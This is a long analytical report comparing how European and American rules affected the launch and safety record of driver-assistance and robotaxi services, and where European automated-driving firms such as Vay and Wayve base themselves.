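Tesla does not fit this explanation. Its Model Y was the best-selling car in Europe in 2023, so the company had a strong commercial reason to launch quickly. The EU is also a large market, with about 10.6 million new cars in 2024 against roughly 16 million in the United States. Verne opened its service in Croatia, which has fewer than four million people, because it was the company's home country.

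### Capital

Access to capital matters mostly for driverless taxis. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 alone, and GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before giving up on it. No European company has had comparable funding for a robotaxi service, and a firm with ten cars cannot learn as much or spread its costs as widely as one with 3,000.

European carmakers did have money for driverless technology, however. Volkswagen made an investment worth $2.6 billion in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh developer it owned jointly with Ford, and the two companies closed it in October 2022. Money did not save the American company Cruise after the San Francisco crash either.

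Christoph Stiller, who researches self-driving cars at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gave the Pforzheimer-Zeitung a different reason. He considers Levels 3 and 4 about equally demanding technically. Carmakers build Level 3 for customers who drive their own cars, he said, while Level 4 means running taxis in large cities, which companies such as Waymo do and traditional carmakers do not. On this view, German companies could build driverless cars but lacked a business that would use them. Stiller said Germany was very strong in Level 3, but Level 4 worried him.

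Lack of capital doesn't explain the lags in driver assistance, because Tesla, GM and Ford could all afford to take their systems through European approval.

### Weak demand

Weak demand helped end Level 3 at both German makers. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung reports that too few BMW buyers probably wanted a feature that worked only at lower speeds.

Usage of Super Cruise is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Dnistran reports that in mid-2025 GM had more than 500,000 cars with the system on the road and just over 200,000 people using it each month. That is about two users for every five cars, even though most new cars came with a free three-year trial. If those people drove the 40 million hands-free miles a month that GM claimed, each averaged about 200 miles a month.

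Use has since grown. By April 2026 nearly 750,000 vehicles in North America had the system and customers had driven a billion miles with it, according to GM. Dutch Tesla owners took up FSD Supervised quickly, which also suggests that Europeans want such features.

Analysts disagree about which features people will pay for. Sam Abuelsamid, of the research firm Telemetry, expects buyers to pay more once they can take their eyes off the road, because that gives them back some of their time (St. John and Householder, 2026, *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*). Drive Pilot already allowed that, and few people bought it, but it worked only in a narrow set of conditions, so Abuelsamid may still be right. GM and several rivals aim to launch systems in 2028 that work at motorway speeds on more roads.

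Demand can explain a launch lag only if it is weaker in Europe than in the United States. Mercedes-Benz found too few Level 3 customers in both places, which explains why the system disappeared but not why one continent got it first.

### China, South Korea and Australia

Comparing Europe with other places that restrict driving features helps separate the effect of the rules from other causes. In China, Tesla began rolling out FSD Supervised to some cars on 4 December 2026 after regulatory delays, Claims Journal reports. That was 49 months after the North American release, the same lag the EU will have if its member states vote yes on 15 December. Tesla had given Chinese owners a more limited city-driving function in February 2025.

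This does not prove that the European process is reasonable. Chinese authorities also want to approve such software before its release, so the same requirement may have caused the delay in both places. Data rules added another obstacle in China. Musk complained in January 2025 that the Chinese government would not let Tesla send its video abroad for training, while the US government would not let the company train the software in China.

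Chinese rules have not delayed every company's features equally. The carmaker XPeng began offering assisted city driving in Guangzhou in September 2022, before Tesla had opened its system to all North American buyers. Mercedes-Benz launched its hands-free system in China before it did so in Germany or the United States, according to DeMattia. So requiring approval beforehand did not delay features in China in general. Tesla's problems there had a lot to do with its being an American company whose cars collect a great deal of video.

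South Korea provides a better test of whether the rules cause the delay. Under its free trade agreement with the United States, Korea accepts cars that comply with American safety standards. When Tesla launched FSD Supervised there in November 2025, owners of the American-built Model S and Model X could use it. Owners of the far more common Model Y and Model 3 could not, because those cars came from Shanghai and had to meet rules close to Europe's. The company, roads and drivers were the same, and the main difference was which standards applied to the car. This is strong evidence that European-style rules can keep a finished feature from customers.

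Australia shows why a company's claim that regulation kept a feature out of a market is not enough to establish the cause. GM blamed government regulation for the absence of Super Cruise there. But Stopford notes that GM also sold the Cadillac Lyriq in Australia without lane centring, a feature that inexpensive Chinese brands offer. Tesla launched FSD Supervised there in September 2025. Super Cruise and FSD Supervised may raise different legal questions, but regulation was evidently not a complete bar to advanced driver assistance, and GM also had mapping costs to consider.

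### Differences within Europe

The EU countries that have accepted FSD Supervised all relied on the same Dutch evidence under Article 39. Dutch drivers waited 41 months, Lithuanians 42 and Italians 48, and Germans were still waiting in early December. Tesla's money, its original application and its decision to enter Europe were the same everywhere, so they cannot explain these differences. National authorities caused them, but the extra time was not all idle. Italy approved a version with a much lower speed margin than the one Lithuania accepted.

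Tesla's timing and the Dutch review determined most of the wait. Individual governments' choices added one to eight months, which is short compared with the 41 months that came before.

Britain applies the same UN Regulations as the EU but can grant exemptions without asking other governments. It allowed Ford's BlueCruise 15 months before the Commission's approval let Ford offer it in France, Italy and ten other countries. Preparing the roads in those countries may have taken some of that time, but much of the delay was likely due to the need for member states to agree. Germany's example supports this, because it used the provisional approval that Article 39 allows and had BlueCruise within months of Britain.

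Comparing Croatia and Germany suggests that national law is only one of several conditions for launching driverless taxis. Both countries belong to the same vehicle approval system. Germany passed a detailed law early and had a much larger car industry, but the first public robotaxi service opened in Zagreb, where a local company wanted to run one.

### What economists have measured for medical devices

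Seven launches are too few for a statistical estimate of how approval rules affect launch dates. Economists Matthew Grennan and Robert Town studied far more products in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), which examines coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold a heart patient's artery open. For stents, Europe had the laxer rules. Makers had to show that a stent was safe and performed as intended, while the American regulator also required clinical trials of its effectiveness. Makers usually launched in Europe first, and many European stents never reached American patients. Grennan and Town modelled how doctors learn about a stent's quality and how makers decide when to enter a market, to weigh the information gained from trials against the delay. They estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance and that Europe would have gained from more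 testing before sale. They also found that better monitoring after sale could allow earlier release.

The study is relevant to cars because the order of launches followed the rules, with products reaching Europe first where its requirements were lighter. That makes it hard to attribute late European launches simply to caution or a smaller market. The size of the effect does not carry over to driving software. A stent maker has to run a long trial before it can sell in the United States, and the product then stays the same, whereas Tesla kept changing FSD Supervised throughout its European review.

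## Does approval before release make driving software safer?

European rules account for up to about 26 months of the wait for FSD Supervised. The delay may have protected people by allowing the review to remove something dangerous, or harmed them by holding back software that would have prevented crashes. No published evidence is good enough to show which effect was larger. The evidence on driverless taxis is much better and favours the software. But Waymo built its record under both California's staged permits and Arizona's lighter rules, so it does little to show which kind of regulation works better.

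### What each side has to show

Advocates of early release have to show that a driver using the software crashes less than the same driver would without it, in the same car and on the same roads. They also have to show that waiting did not improve the product much, because a better version released later can make up for some of the delay.

Advocates of prior approval have to show that examiners find or change things the maker would have left alone and a recall would have fixed only after someone got hurt. A list of American crashes does not prove this, since human drivers crash too. Their best example is the speed margin that Tesla cut for Europe, though nobody has measured how many injuries this prevents.

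ETSC's June letter to ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), demands independent proof that the system improves safety and introduces no new risks. The first demand is reasonable, but few safety devices could meet the second if governments took it literally. Airbags have killed people, but regulators require them because they save many more.

### The American record of FSD Supervised

Carrier Management reports that NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and the older Autopilot in May 2026. Two of them most directly concern how FSD Supervised drives.

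The first concerns red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA opened the case in October 2025 with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. The agency had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light, in some cases after stopping completely. Other drivers complained that the car turned or moved into an oncoming lane. The driver of a Level 2 system is supposed to catch such errors, so NHTSA is investigating whether the software acts too suddenly for an attentive driver to stop it.

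Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since fixed the problem there. The case is a good argument for learning from public roads, because no test programme of reasonable length would have included that junction. But drivers who had not chosen to take part in a test were also using the junction.

The second investigation concerns glare, fog and other conditions that blind the cameras, which are the only sensors FSD uses to see the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. The software either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla believed that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA suspects that Tesla missed some crashes because limits in the company's data kept it from identifying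 them consistently.

Correction after release can be slow. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. NHTSA opened its investigation that October and moved it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, 28 months after the crash. The case now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA has to complete the engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

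In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using automated driving assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla blacked out its explanation in the public reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software stopped the cars.

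Crash reports also leave out software errors that alert drivers catch in time to prevent a crash. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had watched clips of drivers taking over at the last second because the software had not recognised pedestrians on a crossing.

### Drivers who stop watching

Some drivers are not alert. NBC News collected 43 videos of Tesla drivers sleeping or not paying attention, 17 of them from 2026, and found 13 traffic citations in California. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that owners fool the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps in his moving car said that as the system improved, "the taboo has fallen away". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the transportation secretary what the government would do about it.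 He also objected that the car prompts drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", which could be read as advice to switch the system on.

The forty-three videos show that people can defeat the monitoring that RDW based much of its approval on, though they can't show how common this is among more than a million users. The owner's remark also illustrates the main worry about Level 2 software generally, which is that drivers stay awake when a system fails every ten minutes but not when it fails every few months.

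The NTSB found similar problems at Ford. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In San Antonio, the driver was looking at the navigation screen. Ford's system warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the clock. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone, and was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The system would not have warned her if she was holding the phone in line with the road.

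Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because it feared that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention this. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to have driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or a phone, to record what the system was doing before a crash, and to notify the manufacturer of crashes automatically. It also asked the Transportation Department for guidelines on how manufacturers should design such systems, including a maximum speed.

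The European Commission authorised BlueCruise in July 2024, about four months after the second crash and 20 months before the NTSB published its findings, so European reviewers could not have used them. Part of the safety that Europe gains by waiting comes from the lessons of American crashes, and Europe gets this benefit only if somebody investigates those crashes before it approves the software.

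### What insurers found about partial automation

In a 2024 study summarised by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes. It compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After allowing for differences such as headlights and visibility, it found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation and concluded that these systems are mainly convenience features. ETSC quoted this conclusion to ministers as the NTSB's own, but the NTSB was summarising the IIHS study.

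This method has an important advantage over Tesla's because it counts all of a car's crashes, whether or not the system was on, so the software can't look safer just because it was used on easier miles. But the Nissans and BMWs studied were older cars that could do little more than stay in a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, so the result may not apply to software that stops at lights and turns at junctions.

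Other research suggests that greater capability may help less than hoped. The NTSB cites studies in which drivers did more unrelated things behind the wheel when later versions of a maker's system steered for longer without interruption. In an IIHS survey of owners of three brands, 12 to 52 per cent were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, depending on the brand.

### How Tesla builds its safety figures

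In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, described a car on FSD as ten times safer. That number came from comparing Tesla crashes in which an airbag went off with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many cars need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the comparison counted many more crashes for human drivers. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides and got a factor of about three.

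Benedetti warned that three was still too high, for reasons that have nothing to do with the definition of a crash.

- Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles as a whole 12.8 years. Newer cars of every make have features such as emergency braking that prevent crashes.
- Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
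- People who buy FSD may be older, richer and more careful than the average driver, and may live where roads are better.
- Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and often avoid it in complicated traffic.

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation and began separating motorways from other roads. It now claims seven times fewer major collisions than the average American driver, but still compares airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, points to a better baseline on the same Tesla page. Teslas that people drive themselves, with the usual safety features on, go about 5 million miles between major collisions, while those using FSD go 8.9 million, or 1.8 times as far.

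Koopman also found evidence of how much drivers might matter. Away from motorways, Teslas built before 2014 went 776,000 miles between major collisions, against 505,000 for the average American car. Those Teslas had no active safety features, so software cannot explain why they went about 50% farther. Either Tesla owners drive better or in safer places, or Tesla's count misses some crashes, which is possible because a very violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving by hand.

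According to a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Tesla's statistics are misleading and gaps in NHTSA's data let the company make such claims.

### How road mix creates a benefit from nothing

Tesla's baseline for the average American car is one major collision per 1.5 million miles on motorways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere, or about 67 and 198 collisions per 100 million miles. A driving system with no effect on safety would therefore show fewer collisions per mile than manual driving if owners used it mainly on motorways and did most of their town driving by hand.

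| Road | Collisions per 100 million miles | Miles with software | Collisions with software | Miles by hand | Collisions by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 67 | 70 million | 47 | 30 million | 20 |
| Other roads | 198 | 30 million | 59 | 70 million | 139 |
| All roads | | 100 million | 106 | 100 million | 159 |

The useless system appears to prevent a third of all major collisions. Even if the software raised the collision rate by 20 per cent on both kinds of road, it would have about 127 collisions in its 100 million miles, still 20 per cent fewer than the drivers had by hand.

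Tesla now splits its figures into motorways and other roads, which removes this particular error. But the same error can occur within each category. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which ordinary state highways had 6.5 times the death rate of the state's toll motorway, and Tesla does not explain clearly which roads it counts as highways. "Other roads" covers both a quiet suburban street and a busy junction at night in the rain, where a cautious owner drives manually.

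Tesla's evidence for European regulators is better than its American marketing. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of studies supporting its application, compares FSD Supervised with Teslas driven manually with safety features on, and finds 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD Supervised, depending on the type of road. This comparison mostly accounts for the age of the cars, but not for drivers choosing when to use the system. It also measures the combined performance of the software and the human supervising it.

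### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars are easier to study because they have no driver to choose easy miles or take over when the software fails. Waymo compares them with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the kinds of roads and neighbourhoods they drive through, and counts the same type of crash for both. Its researchers publish in peer-reviewed journals and acknowledge the limits of their data.

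In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that, over 56.7 million miles without a driver, the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 79 per cent fewer in which an airbag went off. Waymo was studying its own cars, and human benchmarks always involve some guesswork because people do not report every minor crash. But errors in the benchmark would have to be enormous to explain the gap in airbag crashes. The study could not settle whether Waymo prevents deaths, because human drivers would have had fewer than one death over that distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

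This is strong evidence that driverless software can be much safer than human drivers, but weak evidence for either kind of regulation. California gave Cruise the same permission as Waymo less than two months before the San Francisco crash, so the officials who examined both companies did not distinguish between them. Their power to withdraw a permit after the crash did more good.

Waymo's results are also weak evidence about FSD Supervised. Tesla designed that system to rely on the driver to catch its mistakes, so its safety depends on whether the driver does.

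### RAND's model of the cost of waiting

The best-known calculation of the harm from delay was published before any of these services carried paying passengers without a driver. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared policies that allowed driverless cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. It modelled many possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the software improved. In nearly all of them, the 10 per cent policy saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

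The reasoning is simple. Crashes that a slightly better driver would have prevented keep happening each year, and the cars would take decades to spread through the fleet, so a late start delays everything that follows. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The cars really are 10 per cent safer at release, and somebody can verify it.
- They keep improving after release.
- Early crashes do not turn the public or the authorities against the technology.

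The dispute over FSD Supervised is about whether the first assumption holds. The third did not hold for Cruise, whose driverless service never resumed. The model also concerned cars that drive themselves, so it does not cover what happens when drivers of a Level 2 car pay less attention.

European approval does not require anything like a 90 per cent improvement, though advocates of early release sometimes cite the RAND study against it. Article 39's test, "at least as safe", is a lower bar than the study's 10 per cent improvement. The study is a reason to prove safety sooner, but not to release software without that proof.

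If Waymo's figures are right, driverless taxis passed or nearly reached the strictest of RAND's thresholds some time ago, and keeping them off European streets would lead to more deaths. So far, however, money has probably been a bigger obstacle to those taxis than Europe's rules. The rules did delay FSD Supervised, but its benefit is unproven.

### The first months on European roads

RDW reported no "relevant incidents" in the first 24 million kilometres of Dutch driving with FSD Supervised, up to about mid-June 2026. At the start of December, it still reported no incidents that had required it to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026). RDW did not publish how far the cars had driven by then or how often drivers had taken over.

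Collision figures are available for the Netherlands from 10 April to 5 June and for Belgium from mid-June to the end of August. The Dutch figures come from Tesla and were reported by EVWire and in Tesla North's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (2026). Matta's *150 vs. 1* calls the Belgian figures official but does not identify who compiled them.

| | Distance with FSD Supervised | Collisions | Distance by hand | Collisions | Collisions expected with FSD at the rate for driving by hand |
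|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch motorways | 16.6 million km | 0 | 158.7 million km | 33 | 3.5 |
| Other Dutch roads | 7.0 million km | 3 | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Belgian roads except motorways | 9.5 million km | 1 | 146.9 million km | 150 | 9.7 |

Tesla reported three Dutch collisions by 5 June, and RDW reported no relevant incidents about ten days later. RDW must therefore not count at least some collisions as "relevant", so its statement is less reassuring than it seems.

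If the software made no difference, a run with no collisions on Dutch motorways would still occur about three times in a hundred, so luck could explain that result, though not easily. It cannot explain the Belgian result, where drivers had one collision instead of nearly ten. The software may be responsible for much of that difference, but drivers could also have taken over in difficult places or just before a collision. New owners may also watch more carefully in their first weeks, especially as they must pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. About 70 per cent of the Dutch distance was on motorways, the same share as in the example with the useless system.

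Taken at face value, the Belgian figures imply that the system would have prevented about nine collisions off the motorway in eleven weeks, or three or four a month in one small country. That is a rough measure of the harm from waiting. Matta does not report how serious the 150 collisions were. The figures also cover far too little driving to estimate an effect on deaths. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres, so about 0.1 deaths would be expected in 24 million kilometres.

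ETSC reports that the Danish motoring association FDM did its own assessment of the system and found what FDM called a serious error in its behaviour. Dutch drivers have also filmed their cars crossing solid lane lines.

### Why nobody can compare the two systems yet

American crash reports do not include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and some carmakers' crashes are counted more completely than others'. Tesla accounted for 2,439 Level 2 incidents reported between July 2021 and December 2025, or about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford had reported 35. The gap reflects how carmakers learn of crashes more than how safe their systems are. Tesla's cars transmit crash reports automatically, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. The NTSB concluded that carmakers are probably missing many Level 2 crashes, even though more than half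 of the new cars from the major makers it examined can run a Level 2 system.

The mileage exists in Europe, but RDW does not publish the test results or the monthly reports. No European body has the NTSB's job of investigating crashes independently and publishing what it finds. ETSC's *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe* (2025) calls for an EU agency to do this for partially automated systems.

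Even with full data from both continents, a direct comparison of crash rates would also reflect differences in roads, drivers, speed settings and software versions. Europe has accidentally made a better test possible, because twelve countries switched on the same system at different times between April and November 2026 and fifteen did not. Insurers could compare claims for all Teslas in the Netherlands and Germany before and after April. Counting every crash, whether or not the system was on, would prevent owners' choice of when to use the software from distorting the result, as in the IIHS study. With 40,000 Dutch cars, this could detect a change in ordinary collisions within a year or so, though not in deaths. It would measure whether the approved version makes driving safer, but to find out what the approval process added, researchers would also need the same figures for the version that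 Americans got without prior approval.

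## Where do automated driving companies base themselves, and do the rules decide it?

Permission to drive largely determines where automated driving companies test and sell. It has much less influence on where they keep their head offices and engineers, which usually stay near the founders' universities, their investors and the carmakers that buy the software. Vay, a Berlin company that does nearly all its business in Las Vegas, has followed this pattern so far, but its American operations are growing much faster than its European ones.

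### Vay in Hamburg and Las Vegas

Vay rents out cars and delivers them by remote driving. An employee at a desk with a steering wheel, pedals and screens drives the empty car to the customer, who then drives it themselves. A remote driver takes it away afterwards. One remote driver can handle up to ten cars a day, according to The Next Web (2025). Because a human is always driving, Vay's service is not an automated driving system, and Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles does not cover it.

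Thomas von der Ohe, Vay's chief executive, was building self-driving shuttles in Silicon Valley in 2017. He noticed that every year the industry still promised driverless cars within three years. He quit, moved back to Europe and founded Vay in Berlin in 2018 with two other European engineers, Fabrizio Scelsi and Bogdan Djukic. They wanted to build a technology company "at the heart of Europe", he told the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. He also said his Silicon Valley experience helped him raise money. By January 2024 Vay had raised about $110 million from investors including Kinnevik of Sweden, Eurazeo of France and Coatue, an American fund, according to DW's *German firm starts remote-driving car service in Las Vegas* (2024).

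In Germany, Vay depended on individual exemptions. According to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, it has had one for Bergedorf, a district of Hamburg, since the end of 2022. In February 2023 it drove a car through Hamburg with nobody inside. Vay's *A historic moment* (2023) called this a first for European public roads, though Swedish and British firms had already driven other kinds of vehicles with nobody inside.

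Vay was preparing its American business by then. At about the time it got the Hamburg exemption, it had hired Caleb Varner, who had run Uber's car rental business. In May 2023 it opened an office in a city-run innovation centre in Las Vegas. Vay's *Expanding horizons* (2023) quotes von der Ohe saying he was encouraged by the responses of American regulators, city governments and potential customers. He did not complain about Germany, where Vay had its head office and most of its more than 150 staff, and had applied for further permits.

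Vay's paid service opened in Las Vegas in January 2024 with 20 electric Kias. Von der Ohe said at the time that he hoped for a legal framework that would let him launch in Germany too, and Vay saw the United States as a huge market with poor public transport (The Next Web, *German roads in sight for teledriving startup Vay after US launch*, 2024). The company later put more weight on the law, explaining in July 2025 that it had launched in the United States because it had no "clear regulatory path in Germany" (Vay, 2025).

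That explanation is probably right about the order of the launches. Vay had a working product and a German workforce, and an exemption for one district is a poor basis for a business that needs hundreds of cars. But the company gave that explanation while welcoming a German regulation it had helped to inform, so it had a reason to stress the law. Vay's hiring of Varner suggests that it would have gone to America anyway, though perhaps not first.

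### What Vay has done since

European public funding did not bring Vay's business back to Europe. In September 2024 the EIB lent Vay €34 million, backed by the EU's InvestEU programme. Von der Ohe said the loan would help the company expand "especially across Europe", according to the EIB. At the end of 2025, Vay's European service consisted of two cars for employees at the port of Antwerp, run with the Belgian car-sharing company Poppy. Vay's *In this edition* (2025) describes this as the first phase of a pilot.

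Vay's Las Vegas service grew quickly over the same period. Customers took about 17,000 trips in the first 18 months and more than 60,000 in total by late April 2026, when the fleet had reached 175 cars. Vay (2026) also announced a larger office in the city, dozens of new jobs and plans to expand to more American cities. By the summer, the total had passed 100,000 trips, according to Vay's *In this edition*, which still mentions software events at the Berlin office but no German launch.

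The next large sum came from Grab, a ride-hailing company in Singapore, which agreed in November 2025 to invest $60 million. Grab would add $350 million within a year of closing the deal if Vay met targets that include the number of American cities served and the permits for operating in them (Vay, 2025). If Grab completes both investments and exercises all its rights, it could own most of Vay after three years.

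Vay's case shows that the effects of permission and capital are hard to separate. Nevada's permission gave Vay a business to show investors, and Grab's investment then rewarded further growth in places that give permission. The parent is still a German limited company, and its engineers still work in Berlin. A majority owner in Singapore, running a mainly American business, would have less reason than the founders to keep them there.

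### Germany's rules on remote driving

Germany's regulation on remote driving came into force on 1 December 2025, nearly two years after the remote-driving company Vay opened in Las Vegas. An early draft of the regulation, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), lists keeping jobs and value creation in Germany among its aims.

*Germany*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, sets out the country's conditions for remote driving. The keeper of the vehicles needs a licence from the KBA and approval of the operating area from the state authorities. Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held a driving licence for three years and complete special training. The cars may not exceed 80 km/h and must bring themselves to a safe state if the radio link fails. The regulation is a five-year trial.

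One condition is that the keeper of the car must employ the remote driver, so companies such as Vay cannot offer remote drivers to people who own their cars. Von der Ohe has repeatedly described such a service, in which a remote driver takes you home in your own car after a party. Vay can meet the condition with a fleet it owns and staffs itself, but supplying remote drivers to another company's fleet would be harder.

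The regulation also treats the remote driver as the driver under traffic law, without adjusting the driver's duties. After a breakdown, for example, a driver must put out a warning triangle, which a remote driver cannot do. The same problem held up driverless lorries in the United States.

Other EU countries do not have to accept a German licence for remote driving. Only individual member states regulate it, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, so Vay cannot use one approval to sell across the Union as a carmaker can. But Germany alone has far more people than Nevada. Vay has had a legal route in Germany for a year and planned to open its rental service in Berlin, according to Carscoops. It still kept expanding in Las Vegas first, which suggests that the earlier lack of a German law was only part of the reason it went there, or that an early start creates advantages that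 a later law does not remove.

### Eleven European firms

Most of the better-known automated driving firms founded in Europe have kept their head offices in their home countries, regardless of who owns them now. The table includes Vay and Starship, whose small delivery robots use pavements, because both faced the same choice of where to operate.

| Firm | Founded in | Head office | Owner or backers | First driving in public | Expansion abroad and the reason |
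|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vay | Berlin, 2018 | Berlin | Kinnevik, Coatue, Eurazeo, Grab | Hamburg, and a paid service in Las Vegas from 2024 | Las Vegas, for lack of a German legal route and because of American demand |
| Wayve | Cambridge, 2017 | London | SoftBank, Nvidia, Microsoft | Supervised tests in Cambridge, 2018 | Offices in California, Germany and Japan, for test data and carmaker customers |
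| Oxa | Oxford, 2014 | Oxford | Private investors, including BP's venture arm | Empty vehicle in Oxford, 2022 | Supplies American shuttle operators |
| Five | Cambridge, 2015 | Absorbed by Bosch | Bosch, from 2022 | Supervised tests in London, 2019 | None |
| Einride | Stockholm, 2016 | Stockholm | Private investors; agreed in 2025 to list in New York | Lorry without a cab in Jönköping, 2019 | United States, to carry freight for American customers |
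| Verne | Zagreb, 2019 | Zagreb | Private investors including Kia, and EU recovery money | Paid taxi service in Zagreb, 2026 | None before its home launch |
| Fernride | Munich, 2019 | Munich | Quantum Systems, a German drone maker | Mainly factory yards and ports | Port work in Estonia, for a customer |
| Navya | Lyon area, 2014 | Lyon area | Macnica of Japan, after insolvency in 2023 | Shuttles in Sion, Switzerland, 2016 | Michigan plant, to supply American customers |
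| EasyMile | Toulouse, 2014 | Toulouse | Investors have included Alstom and Continental | Shuttle trials from 2015 | Shuttles for American cities and campuses |
| AImotive | Budapest, 2015 | Budapest | Stellantis bought it in 2022 | Supervised tests in Europe and California | Californian office, for testing and customers |
| Starship | Tallinn, 2014 | San Francisco | Private investors | Pavement deliveries | Head office in San Francisco, with most engineers in Estonia |

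Only Starship moved its head office to the United States, and driving rules do not explain the move well. Estonia and Virginia both legalised delivery robots on pavements in 2017. American university campuses, where thousands of students order food within a small area, became one of Starship's main markets.

Foreign buyers and investors changed who controls several of these firms, but the engineers stayed where they were. A Japanese group now owns Navya's shuttles, but the work stayed near Lyon. Stellantis bought AImotive for its engineers in Budapest, so it had little reason to move them.

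The American market was not always easier for European vehicles. EasyMile and Navya imported their shuttles under special NHTSA exemptions, which let the agency intervene immediately. In February 2020, NHTSA stopped EasyMile's shuttles from carrying passengers in ten states after a passenger in Columbus, Ohio, fell from her seat.

The rules may have affected what these firms built more than where they built it. Fernride automates lorries in ports and factory yards, where it needs no licence for public roads. EasyMile and Navya made slow shuttles for fixed routes, which local authorities could approve one at a time. These businesses are smaller than robotaxi businesses, and the table would list a firm that chose one to avoid the licensing process simply as having stayed in its home country. Customers also wanted yard automation regardless of the rules, so the table cannot show how much the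 rules influenced the choice.

### Wayve and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Wayve, the most successful of these firms, grew up outside the EU's system. Alex Kendall and Amar Shah founded it in 2017 out of research at the University of Cambridge. Its software learns to drive from recorded driving and needs no detailed map of each city. Wayve licenses the software to carmakers, beginning with Nissan, which plans to put it in cars from its 2027 financial year. Most of Wayve's future customers will therefore drive outside Britain, so British law matters little to its licensing business.

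Britain made testing easy long before it allowed driverless services. Since 2015, a government code of practice has let companies test on any public road without a special permit, as long as the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a trained person can take control. Wayve could test cars in London traffic within two years of its founding, while a rival in California needed a state permit to test on public roads.

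Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching it. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company takes legal responsibility for how each vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for driving offences resulting from how the software drives. An operator needs a separate licence if its vehicles carry nobody who can take over.

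This broadly resembles the EU's system, since an authority decides before release. But Britain puts vehicle approval, traffic law and operating licences into a single Act, so a company does not have to look for a country whose traffic law fits its vehicle approval. Most of the Act is not yet in force, and the early pilots have also been slow. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* that Waymo had no permit for London by mid-September, although its own timetable had commercial service starting that month.

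Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is not the reason Wayve started there, because Parliament passed it seven years after the company was founded. It might be why Wayve stayed. The company's largest early funding round, of $1.05 billion, came in May 2024, two weeks before the Act became law, when investors could already see that it would pass. But they were mostly investing in software that could be used in cars around the world, and SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft did not ask Wayve to move to California. Wayve opened an office there that year and began testing on American roads, but kept its head office in London.

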